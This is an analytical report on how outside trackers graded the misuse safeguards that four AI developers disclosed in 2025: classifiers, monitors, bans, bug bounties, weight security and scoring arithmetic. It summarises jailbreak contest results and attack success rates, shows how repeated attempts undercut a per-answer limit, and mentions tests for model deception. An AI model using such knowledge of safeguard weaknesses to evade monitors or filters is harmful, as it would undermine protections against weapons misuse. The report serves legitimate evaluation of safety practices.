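# How outside scorecards graded the misuse safeguards that AI developers disclosed in 2025

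## What did the four developers disclose in 2025, and who graded it?

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each disclosed that one of their AI models might help people make biological or chemical weapons. They released the models anyway, saying their misuse safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Misuse safeguards are measures to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking dangerous answers before users see them, banning accounts, and protecting the model from theft.

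Outsiders know about these safeguards mostly from what the companies publish. Three outside trackers graded the companies on this material: the Future of Life Institute in its AI Safety Index, SaferAI in its risk management ratings, and Zach Stein-Perlman on his website AI Lab Watch and its companion site, AI Safety Claims.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or concede that it may have them and show that the safeguards are sufficient. Stein-Perlman drew this distinction in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from late August 2025. He observed that until about three months earlier, the companies had said their models lacked these abilities.

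That older argument relies on tests before release. Testers switch off the safeguards, ask the model about subjects such as laboratory work with viruses, and compare its answers with those of human experts. Developers publish the results in a system card or model card, the report that accompanies a particular model. A poor result is reassuring, but a good one is ambiguous because knowledge alone does not make a weapon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) called the information in its multiple-choice questions necessary but not sufficient for severe harm.

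A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish frameworks that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by the end of 2025. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

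The developers' thresholds for weapons are similar but not identical. Anthropic's applies to models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's, in the version that applied to its August release, covered models that could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with using no generative AI. METR noted that xAI relied more heavily on benchmark scores.

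By 2025, test results were no longer reassuring. Human experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. xAI reported 60% for one version of Grok 4 and 71% for another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped write the test, measured 46% for Grok 4 on the text questions, about twice the experts' score. High scores did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not say that their models had reached that level. They said that they could not rule it out, or that the model was close, and that they would act as a precaution.

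The change of argument makes the safeguards far more important. If a model cannot help an attacker, it hardly matters whether its filters can be bypassed. Once the company concedes that the model might help, it has to show that its safeguards will stop determined people from getting that help. Outsiders can test part of this by attacking a released model, but they cannot easily find out how often the company's monitors miss misuse or who could steal the model.

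### The four disclosures

All the disclosures came within three months. Anthropic announced its protections on 22 May, according to Megan Crouse in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), and described them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) in July and its card for GPT-5 in August, a few days after Google DeepMind's card. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, according to Microsoft's model catalogue, and described its safeguards six weeks later in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The last column of the table gives the first edition of the AI Safety Index whose evidence period covered each disclosure.

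| Date of disclosure (2025) | Developer and model | The company's position | First Index edition to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so applied them | Summer (evidence to 24 June) |
| 17 July | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Treated the model as "High" without definitive evidence | Winter (evidence to 8 November) |
| 1 August | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level reached; threshold itself undecided | Winter |
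| 7 August | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Treated the "thinking" version as "High", mainly to be ready for later updates | Winter |
| 20 August | xAI, Grok 4 | Biology scores well above experts'; overall risk "low" with safeguards | Winter |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections that Anthropic's framework requires at its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The main protections are classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block those they judge dangerous. At launch, Anthropic used them only for biological weapons. It also added slower monitoring of past conversations and a reward of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer harmful requests across a whole category. For evidence, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on a public contest to get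 past earlier classifiers. Of 339 people who succeeded on a first question about chemical weapons, four succeeded on all eight questions, after an average of 50 hours' work. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for users, was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk. OpenAI explained the rating by saying that several small improvements might together have pushed the model over the threshold. Two automated monitors watch all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier flags biological content and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biological content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set.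 OpenAI also bans users who seek such material and may report them to the police in extreme cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all before launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the safeguarded model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer, multi-step tests.

Google DeepMind published less about its safeguards than about the dangerous ability that prompted them. Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside the company, adversarially tested the model in realistic scenarios and judged that, compared with a web search, it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack. In response, Google DeepMind added what it called model-level and system-level interventions against dangerous answers, as well as rate limits, human review of suspicious conversations and closure of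 abusive accounts. The company based its decision to release the model on an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards deal with the risk. Its own Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case, but the company did not publish it or any figures on how well the safeguards against weapons misuse held up in testing.

xAI at first published nothing. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 17 July that Grok 4 had come out without public safety testing, although xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. In August xAI described two layers of protection: a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. Out of thousands of harmful requests Grok 4 answered almost none,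 and about 1% at most when testers added a jailbreak. Those requests covered serious crime in general, however. xAI gave no separate result for weapons and no measure of how much the filters catch.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind based much of their case on the assumption that an attacker without expertise would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, which Anthropic and OpenAI put at weeks or months. On that view, a single leaked answer does little harm, and the main danger is a universal jailbreak. This is also why Anthropic does not try to stop Claude from giving the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, which anyone can look up. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards would protect less well if a short exchange were enough to help an attacker.

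### Misuse through the service and theft of the weights

Classifiers and account bans work only while people reach a model through the company's own app or API (the connection through which customers' software calls the model), because the company runs the model on computers it controls and can place a check between the model and the user. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it elsewhere without classifiers or monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing. A developer that concedes its model has a dangerous ability therefore has to defend two claims, that the safeguards on its service prevent misuse and that its security prevents theft of the weights.

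The developers' security claims are hard to compare. Anthropic described more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy out so large a file unnoticed. Anthropic also named the kinds of thieves it meant to stop, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded state hackers who target the company specifically, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. OpenAI listed kinds of control, such as access restrictions and monitoring, but did not name the attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind reported that it met SL2, the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that its framework required no more at this threshold. xAI, in a statement that Stein-Perlman quotes, said its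 security would keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

### The three trackers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI, has published the AI Safety Index since December 2024. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was the third. The Institute's staff collect indicators, which are single items of evidence, and group them into domains, and a panel of outside experts grades each domain. The index covers a company's whole conduct, including misuse safeguards, tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblowing rules, user privacy, watermarks and lobbying, so a company's overall grade can change for reasons unrelated to its misuse safeguards.

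SaferAI, a French nonprofit, began publishing its ratings in October 2024. It rates only companies' safety frameworks, which it assesses as risk management documents like those in other hazardous industries. In a framework, a company states what it intends to do across many models, while in a system card it describes what it did for one. SaferAI's ratings therefore reflect what a company promises, which may be weaker or stronger than the protections on its current models.

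Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone. He opened it in April 2024 to grade what the leading developers do about the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 he added AI Safety Claims, where he examines whether the published evidence supports a company's statements about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. His July 2025 post *ChatGPT Agent* describes the new site as mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals. Of the three trackers, his follows the disclosures most closely because he reads each card claim by claim, though readers depend on his judgment alone.

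The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 24 June 2025, a month after Anthropic's disclosure but more than three weeks before OpenAI published its card for ChatGPT Agent. The summer grades for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI therefore do not cover the safeguards those companies described in July and August. The winter edition covered all four companies' disclosures, but the Institute noted that it came too early to include the next round of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

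A SaferAI rating applies only to the version of the framework it assessed. xAI (2025) updated its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, the date of the Grok 4 card. Google DeepMind released Deep Think under the February 2025 version of its framework, and by December it had moved to version 3.0, whose reworded weapons threshold extends to attackers with medium resources. Stein-Perlman updates his pages as he goes, with no common closing date. He had a page on ChatGPT Agent within about a week of its release, but in late August he cautioned that parts of AI Safety Claims did not yet reflect GPT-5 or the recent news from xAI.

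## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a grade?

Every grade in the AI Safety Index is an average of letter grades from outside experts. For each edition, the Future of Life Institute picks the indicators, picks the companies, gathers the evidence and sends it to the experts for grading.

### Indicators, companies and evidence

The winter 2025 edition, the first to cover all four developers' disclosures, has 35 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (7), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Some indicators are test results, such as a model's score on a public benchmark. Others describe conduct, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for which public evidence could distinguish the companies. It admits that this leaves out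 important practices, such as spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, which companies rarely disclose. Reviewers therefore received little evidence about protection against weight theft beyond what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

The Institute chose the seven companies that had made the ten models ranked highest on LMArena, a public leaderboard, on 8 October 2025. It kept Meta as an eighth for one more edition because Meta was still investing heavily in advanced AI. It then assigned each company a flagship model. The flagship models of the four developers that conceded a weapons risk were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

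The choice of flagship matters most for Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the company's early-warning level for weapons, and its model card came out well within the evidence period. But the material on weapons tests and mitigations that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had stayed below that level.

The Institute's staff collected evidence until 8 November. They used model cards, research papers, policy documents, testimony, benchmark results and press reports, preferring the companies' own documents when available. Journalists provided information about some practices that the companies had not disclosed.

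The staff also emailed each company a survey of 34 questions on 13 October, with answers due by the end of the month. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about models used inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most are multiple choice, and companies may skip any question. The Institute publishes the answers after grading. They can fill gaps in the other evidence. For example, xAI used the survey to report that outsiders had tested Grok 4 before release, though it did not name them.

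All this goes into six grading sheets, one per domain. For each indicator, the sheet has a definition, a reason for including it and a table of what the staff found about each company. A scale below the tables describes an A, B, C, D and F. In Safety Frameworks, for instance, a B means a robust framework with defined thresholds, oversight and only minor gaps, and a D means a weak one with vague mitigations.

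The Risk Assessment scale is odder because it combines the quality of a company's tests with how well it controls serious harms. A company with excellent tests and poor safeguards fits none of the five descriptions, so each reviewer has to decide which of the two matters more.

### From letters to an overall grade

Eight machine-learning professors and governance specialists from universities and nonprofits, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, graded the winter edition. The Future of Life Institute says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They received the sheets on 10 November and had until 20 November to return them.

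Reviewers graded only the domains in their own field. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F, and could add a short justification. They did not grade individual indicators, and the Institute set no weights for them, so a reviewer who thought one indicator decisive could base the domain grade on it alone.

The Institute then converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and F is 0. If at least three reviewers had graded a domain, the average of their grades became the company's domain score. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The Institute rounded down when converting scores back to letters, so Google DeepMind's 2.68 in Risk Assessment is a C+, because a B- starts at 2.7.

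### What changed between July and December 2025

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the summer edition on 17 July. Six reviewers had graded seven companies between 24 June and 9 July. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition on 2 December. For that edition, the Institute added two reviewers, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, and one company, Alibaba Cloud. The survey questions stayed the same, but the grading sheets now included summaries of Chinese regulation and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as context.

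The change most relevant to misuse is in Current Harms. The Future of Life Institute dropped two indicators of how well models withstand attack, one based on a UK AI Security Institute challenge and the other on tests by the technology company Cisco. Both were one-off exercises that nobody could repeat on newer models. The Future of Life Institute replaced the two indicators with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ran them on the latest models.

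Information Sharing gained three indicators: whether a company had signed the EU code, whether it had joined the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and whether it had endorsed a statement on superintelligence. Lobbying moved there from Governance. (The Future of Life Institute lists 33 indicators on its summer page, which fits these changes, although its winter report puts the earlier total at 34.)

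These changes make the two editions harder to compare, even where the overall grade stayed the same. Anthropic got a C+ both times, with scores of 2.64 and then 2.67, but its Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B and its Governance grade fell from A- to B-. Part of the Governance drop may come from moving the lobbying indicator, since Anthropic had supported more regulation than its rivals had.

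In the latest edition, from July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Both additional indicators are in Current Harms. The Future of Life Institute still lets reviewers weight indicators as they choose and keeps their individual grades confidential. The grades still rest largely on public material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

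### Where misuse safeguards enter

Misuse safeguards have no domain of their own and are covered mainly by seven indicators across three domains. The last column of the table shows what each indicator's share of the overall grade would be if reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, which they are not required to do.

| Indicator (winter 2025) | Domain | What it covers | Share if weighted equally |
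|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Control of access to models, prevention of misuse, evidence of safety, monitoring | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | Current Harms | Whether customers can retrain a model until it stops refusing | 1/42 (2.4%) |
| Four sets of safety benchmarks | Current Harms | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, along with fairness, honesty and privacy | 4/42 (9.5%) |
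| Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities | Risk Assessment | Rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks and similar flaws | 1/36 (2.8%) |

Risk Treatment is the indicator that comes closest to grading misuse safeguards directly. The Future of Life Institute took it and the domain's other three indicators from SaferAI's method. As evidence, the institute's staff recorded both what each company's framework promises and what the company applied to its flagship model, such as GPT-5's monitoring classifiers or Grok 4's filters. Another indicator, Risk Analysis and Evaluation, also partly concerns safeguards because it covers whether a company has set measurable tests for them.

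The fine-tuning indicator covers access that a company grants, not theft of model weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which can weaken its refusals. The company's filters stay on when customers fine-tune on its own platform, but released weights come without them. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning, the Institute assumes that outsiders cannot fine-tune its best model or download the weights.

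The benchmarks contain the most direct measurements, but these are mixed with many others. The Center for AI Safety's set has six tests. One measures how often a model refuses hazardous expert-level questions about viruses, and the others include tests of overconfidence on exam questions and harmful behaviour in text adventure games. If a reviewer used the average of the six and weighted the seven Current Harms indicators equally, the virology test would make up 1/252 of the overall grade, or 0.4%. Reviewers could see the separate results and were free to give that test far more weight, but nobody outside knows whether they did.

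Other evidence on misuse includes tests of safeguards by outside bodies, which the index grades under Risk Assessment, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on malicious users they have caught, which it grades under Information Sharing. But the seven indicators in the table are the main evidence, and they make up less than a fifth of the overall grade even when all the benchmarks are counted in full.

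### The arithmetic for Anthropic

Anthropic's winter scores were 3.18 for Risk Assessment, 2.43 for Current Harms, 2.65 for Safety Frameworks, 1.22 for Existential Safety, 2.82 for Governance and 3.74 for Information Sharing. Its overall score is therefore:

(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 16.04 / 6 = 2.67

That is a C+, 0.03 short of a B-.

If every reviewer had given Anthropic's framework an A, its Safety Frameworks score would have risen from 2.65 to 4.0, and its overall score by 1.35 / 6, or about 0.23, to 2.90. If only the Risk Treatment part had improved by 1.35, and reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, the overall score would have risen by about 0.06. Either change would have earned Anthropic a B-, but only because its score was already so close to the cutoff.

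If Anthropic had scored zero for Safety Frameworks and kept its other scores, it would have finished on 2.23, which is still a C and still ahead of Google DeepMind's 2.08.

The gap between the two leaders is also a poor guide to their misuse safeguards. Anthropic's scores across the six domains add up to 2.18 points more than OpenAI's. Information Sharing and Current Harms account for 1.40 of those points, and Safety Frameworks accounts for 0.10.

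An overall grade fairly summarizes what a group of experts thinks of a company's conduct across many subjects, but it reveals very little about the company's misuse safeguards. Two companies with the same grade may have very different safeguards, and a company can improve its safeguards a great deal without changing its grade. Readers interested in misuse can learn more from the scores for Safety Frameworks, Current Harms and Risk Assessment, and from the reviewers' comments and the grading sheets, which cover the safeguards separately. The grade also doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out to business customers.

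### Objections to the design

The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.65 might come from reviewers who all gave a C+ or a B-, or from a mixture of As and Ds. With only three graders, if one reviewer raised Anthropic's grade in one domain by a full letter, its domain score would rise by 0.33 and its overall score by 0.06, enough for a B-.

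The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential so that reviewers will be candid. That is a reasonable concern in a small field, where a professor may later want research access or funding from a company they have just failed. But it is a stronger reason to withhold names than to withhold the range of grades. The Institute could publish the number of graders in each domain and the highest and lowest grades without identifying any reviewer.

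The discretionary weights are harder to judge because one reviewer may grade Safety Frameworks mostly on Risk Treatment and another mostly on who inside the company can stop a release. The average of their grades then has no exact meaning. The Future of Life Institute concedes "an inherent tension" between letting experts use their judgment and keeping the grades consistent, but defends the approach because it lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical.

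Letting reviewers choose their own weights is somewhat arbitrary, but fixed weights would be too, and they would force reviewers to count evidence they distrust. One winter reviewer, for example, wanted the benchmark results taken "with a grain of salt". Differences between reviewers also distort the rankings less than the grades, because each reviewer grades all the companies in a domain, so a harsh grader, or one with unusual priorities, applies the same standard to each. It is therefore safer to read the index as showing that Anthropic scored above xAI than as showing that Anthropic deserves a C+.

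The Future of Life Institute itself sets the weights of the six domains, counting them equally. This is a judgment, just as the reviewers' assessments are, and it gives Existential Safety, which concerns plans for controlling future AI systems, the same weight as Current Harms. The Institute includes Existential Safety because leading researchers consider such planning urgent. It openly seeks to influence the industry, describing the purpose of the Index as "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

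The worst-looking objection is that companies get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and for endorsing its own statement. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. Even so, an advocacy group is grading companies on whether they agree with it, and a company could reject the ban and still have excellent safeguards against bioweapons.

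Information Sharing has ten indicators, so under equal weighting each is worth 1/60 of the overall grade, and raising one from an F to an A adds only 0.07 points. The direct effect on the four developers in the winter edition was probably close to zero, since all four answered the survey and none of their leaders endorsed the statement. Anthropic did not answer the survey for the summer edition, but the reviewers still gave it an A- for Information Sharing, the best grade in the domain.

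The two indicators may have affected the rankings lower in the table. The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai signed the statement, and the company answered the survey. Z.ai finished 0.02 points ahead of Meta, which had done neither.

The survey's larger influence is indirect, through the evidence it adds to other domains. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but because of its survey answers, it received the best assessment of any company for the quality of its governance.

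## What did the 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index say about misuse safeguards?

None of the four developers scored above a C+ overall in the July or December 2025 edition. In December, the Future of Life Institute criticized companies for often describing their safeguards only in general terms or by example, with little evidence of what they had put in place.

Each table cell gives the July grade and score, then the December ones. The three domains contain most of the Index's evidence on misuse.

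| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ 2.64 → C+ 2.67 | C 2.15 → C+ 2.65 | C+ 2.50 → B 3.18 | B- 2.80 → C+ 2.43 |
| OpenAI | C 2.10 → C+ 2.31 | C 2.00 → C+ 2.55 | C 2.20 → B 3.00 | B 3.00 → C- 1.77 |
| Google DeepMind | C- 1.76 → C 2.08 | D+ 1.50 → C+ 2.45 | C- 1.80 → C+ 2.68 | C+ 2.50 → C 2.10 |
| xAI | D 1.23 → D 1.17 | D+ 1.50 → D+ 1.50 | F 0.00 → D 1.18 | D+ 1.50 → F 0.57 |

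All four companies' grades rose in Risk Assessment and fell in Current Harms. Much of this shift probably comes from changes in the grading, because it would be odd for all four to have become better at testing and worse at preventing harm within five months.

In July, the Risk Assessment scale measured confidence that a company's tests would detect dangerous capabilities, with a B meaning high confidence and a D meaning low confidence. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that they had "very low confidence" that anyone would detect such capabilities in time, and a reviewer with that view could hardly give a good grade on the July scale. The December scale was based on the quality of the tests.

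In both editions, the index's staff assessed the same model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found no published tests for dangerous capabilities, yet the company's score rose from 0 to 1.00. xAI, which had published a model card with weapons tests between the editions, finished only 0.18 points higher than DeepSeek.

OpenAI's grade for Current Harms fell from B to C-, the largest change in the table. Weaker weapons safeguards probably don't explain the drop, because OpenAI's score on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 harmful requests that a model should refuse, rose from 0.85 with o3 to 0.93 with GPT-5. The reviewers' advice on current harms was that OpenAI should do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users. Anthropic lost points partly because it had begun to train on users' conversations by default.

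### July: most of the safeguards came later

The Future of Life Institute assessed Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 for the July edition. Only Claude Opus 4 had safeguards that its developer had acknowledged might be necessary. The reviewers praised Anthropic's approach to mitigation and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had made some progress in resisting attacks, but concluded that all the models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and misuse.

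Some of the evidence in the 2025 editions was already old. Cisco's researchers had tried automated jailbreaks on 50 harmful prompts, some about chemical and biological weapons. The jailbreaks succeeded on 36% of the prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 86% with GPT-4o and 26% with o1-preview. In the UK AI Security Institute's challenge, attackers succeeded in 1.45% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.46% with o3 and 4.14% with Grok 3. Neither exercise included Claude Opus 4, so neither tested the protections Anthropic had announced in May.

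The reviewers were harsher about the safety frameworks. No company had defined precisely when it would pause development, they found, or how anyone outside could check. One reviewer gave extra weight to safeguards and governance because, if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot." (The promises to pause later became weaker still, according to the July 2026 reviewers, whose findings Axios reported.)

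In July, the Future of Life Institute gave the four companies little advice on misuse safeguards. It asked Anthropic to explain how its tests relate to particular risks, OpenAI to rebuild its safety team, Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails, and xAI to bring its draft framework up to its rivals' standard. Its December advice was much more specific.

### December: what the staff recorded about each company

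#### Anthropic

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model assessed in December, ran under ASL-3, the protections that Anthropic had first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's framework requires the company to protect the service through threat modelling, several layers of defence, adversarial testing, quick repairs and monitoring. It also requires access controls, monitoring and audits to prevent theft of the model weights, and it specifies which attackers the measures against theft must stop.

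Staff at the Future of Life Institute described the deployment measures as high-level outcomes without actionable, measurable protocols. For example, Anthropic has to show that its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability", but the framework sets no figure for how often an attack may succeed or how much effort it should take. Anthropic also had not defined the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

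This criticism of the framework is fair, but Anthropic had published more than that. Its ASL-3 report in May gave figures from a public jailbreaking contest, and in July the Future of Life Institute listed that report in its sheet on Risk Assessment. In December, the institute's staff cited only the framework and the Sonnet 4.5 system card in their table on safeguards. The reviewers then asked Anthropic for measurable thresholds and for clearer evidence that its safeguards reduce the risks they target. They might have asked for the same after reading the May report, since the contest had tested earlier classifiers.

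The staff listed ongoing bug bounties for the four companies, and only Anthropic's covered jailbreaks. Its top reward for a new universal jailbreak had risen to $35,000.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards and describes ways to assess them. Before OpenAI releases a model at the "High" threshold, its staff must write a report on the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguard for each, how well that safeguard worked in tests and how much risk remains. An internal advisory group reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice.

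According to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse harmful requests or give safe partial answers, used classifiers to monitor conversations in real time, took action against accounts that misused the model, and used identifiers to help trace misuse through its API to individual users.

OpenAI has a reason to keep the framework flexible, because safeguards that work today may be obsolete in a year. But that flexibility means OpenAI could release its next model with fewer layers of safeguards and still comply. The reviewers asked OpenAI to define when safeguards take effect, link its thresholds to concrete risks and show that the proposed measures can work in practice.

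OpenAI had the strongest record of outside testing of misuse safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested GPT-5's safeguards, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Index listed outside tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research, but both examined whether the model might deceive or scheme, not whether people could misuse it.

#### Google DeepMind

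Google DeepMind's framework assigns each threshold a general level of security from RAND's scale but doesn't specify the measures. The company explains that it expects the concrete measures needed for each level "to evolve substantially". Under the framework, the company develops safeguards against misuse through its service, tests them, reviews a safety case before release and updates it later if necessary.

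The framework therefore describes how Google DeepMind will decide that its safeguards are sufficient, but not the safeguards themselves. The reviewers told the Future of Life Institute that it was also unclear whether any of the company's internal review bodies could stop a release against its executives' wishes. They asked for measurable criteria and a clear procedure for acting when a model passes a threshold.

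#### xAI

xAI was the only one of the four to set a numerical limit on dangerous answers. Its framework requires Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with SecureBio. Grok 4 also had narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons, while xAI relied on the system prompt for radiological and nuclear ones.

The Future of Life Institute found no connection between the limit and the filters. xAI did not explain what it would change if Grok failed the test, or how strong the filters had to be for Grok to pass. xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, so a failed test might not delay a release.

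A limit of 1 in 20 is also weaker than it seems. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a limit on the average answer rate also needs measures against persistent users, such as monitoring and account bans. The reviewers asked xAI for measurable thresholds, named people to be responsible for each risk, set procedures for acting on warning signs, and more testing before release than Grok 4 had received.

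### How often the models answered dangerous questions

The December edition also included a direct test of one weapons safeguard. The Center for AI Safety measured how models responded to questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts had marked as too dangerous to answer. The table also shows two general measures of refusal from the same edition, both with a best possible score of 1. One of them, HarmBench, tests resistance to jailbreaks.

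| Model | Dangerous virology questions answered | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The Future of Life Institute labels the virology figures as refusals but adds that lower scores are better. DeepSeek's R1, which has few protections, scored 100, so the figures must be the share of questions that the models did not refuse.)

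GPT-5 resisted general attacks best but answered almost all of the virology questions. Grok 4 did worst on both general measures but refused more virology questions than GPT-5 or Gemini, as one might expect of a model with narrow filters for biological weapons. A company's grade for Current Harms is a poor guide to its weapons safeguards, since xAI received an F but may have biology filters that work better than some of its rivals'.

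The result for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that the safeguarded model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests. The Center for AI Safety used different questions, and the grading sheet does not specify whether OpenAI's classifiers were running during its test. A high answer rate also may not be a failure by the companies' own standards. Virology troubleshooting advice is useful to legitimate researchers, and the developers argue that an attacker without expertise would need repeated help.

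xAI tests against its 1-in-20 limit with its own questions, so Grok 4's 55% is not a breach either. But the gap between the two figures shows how much meeting such a limit depends on the choice of questions.

In its commentary on Current Harms, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic had consistently scored highest across the benchmarks, although GPT-5 beat Claude on AIR-Bench and, by 0.01, on the wider set of tests that includes HarmBench. The institute did not discuss the virology results in that commentary.

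### Why did Google DeepMind's Safety Frameworks grade rise?

Google DeepMind went from a D+ to a C+ in Safety Frameworks, the largest rise among the four in that domain. It had published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September, between the two editions. The simplest explanation for the higher grade is that the new version was better. The reviewers praised the addition of harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and the early-warning tests that leave a margin before a model reaches a threshold.

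However, the company already had early warnings in version 2.0, which earned a D+. In July, the Future of Life Institute named the company's alert thresholds as that version's strength.

The reviewers assessed the same frameworks for Anthropic (version 2.2) and OpenAI (version 2) in both editions, yet the companies' scores rose by 0.50 and 0.55. If Google DeepMind had gained as much with its old framework, it would have scored 2.00 to 2.05, a C, rather than the 2.45 it received. On this estimate, changes in the grading account for slightly more than half of its 0.95-point rise, and the new framework accounts for at most 0.45 points.

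This is a rough estimate. Meta's framework had the same version number in both editions, and its score rose by only 0.12. If Meta is the right comparison, most of Google DeepMind's rise would be due to its new framework. But xAI replaced a draft with a finished framework, and its score did not rise. Each domain has so few reviewers that one or two new or more generous ones could produce differences of this size.

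The Future of Life Institute had also changed what it showed the reviewers. In July, the sheet for this domain gave SaferAI's percentage scores for every criterion, and they were low: 36% overall for Anthropic, 34% for OpenAI, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI. A reviewer who has just read that a framework scored 22% may hesitate to give it a C. In December, the institute kept SaferAI's criteria but replaced the percentages with descriptions of each framework and left all the scoring to its own reviewers.

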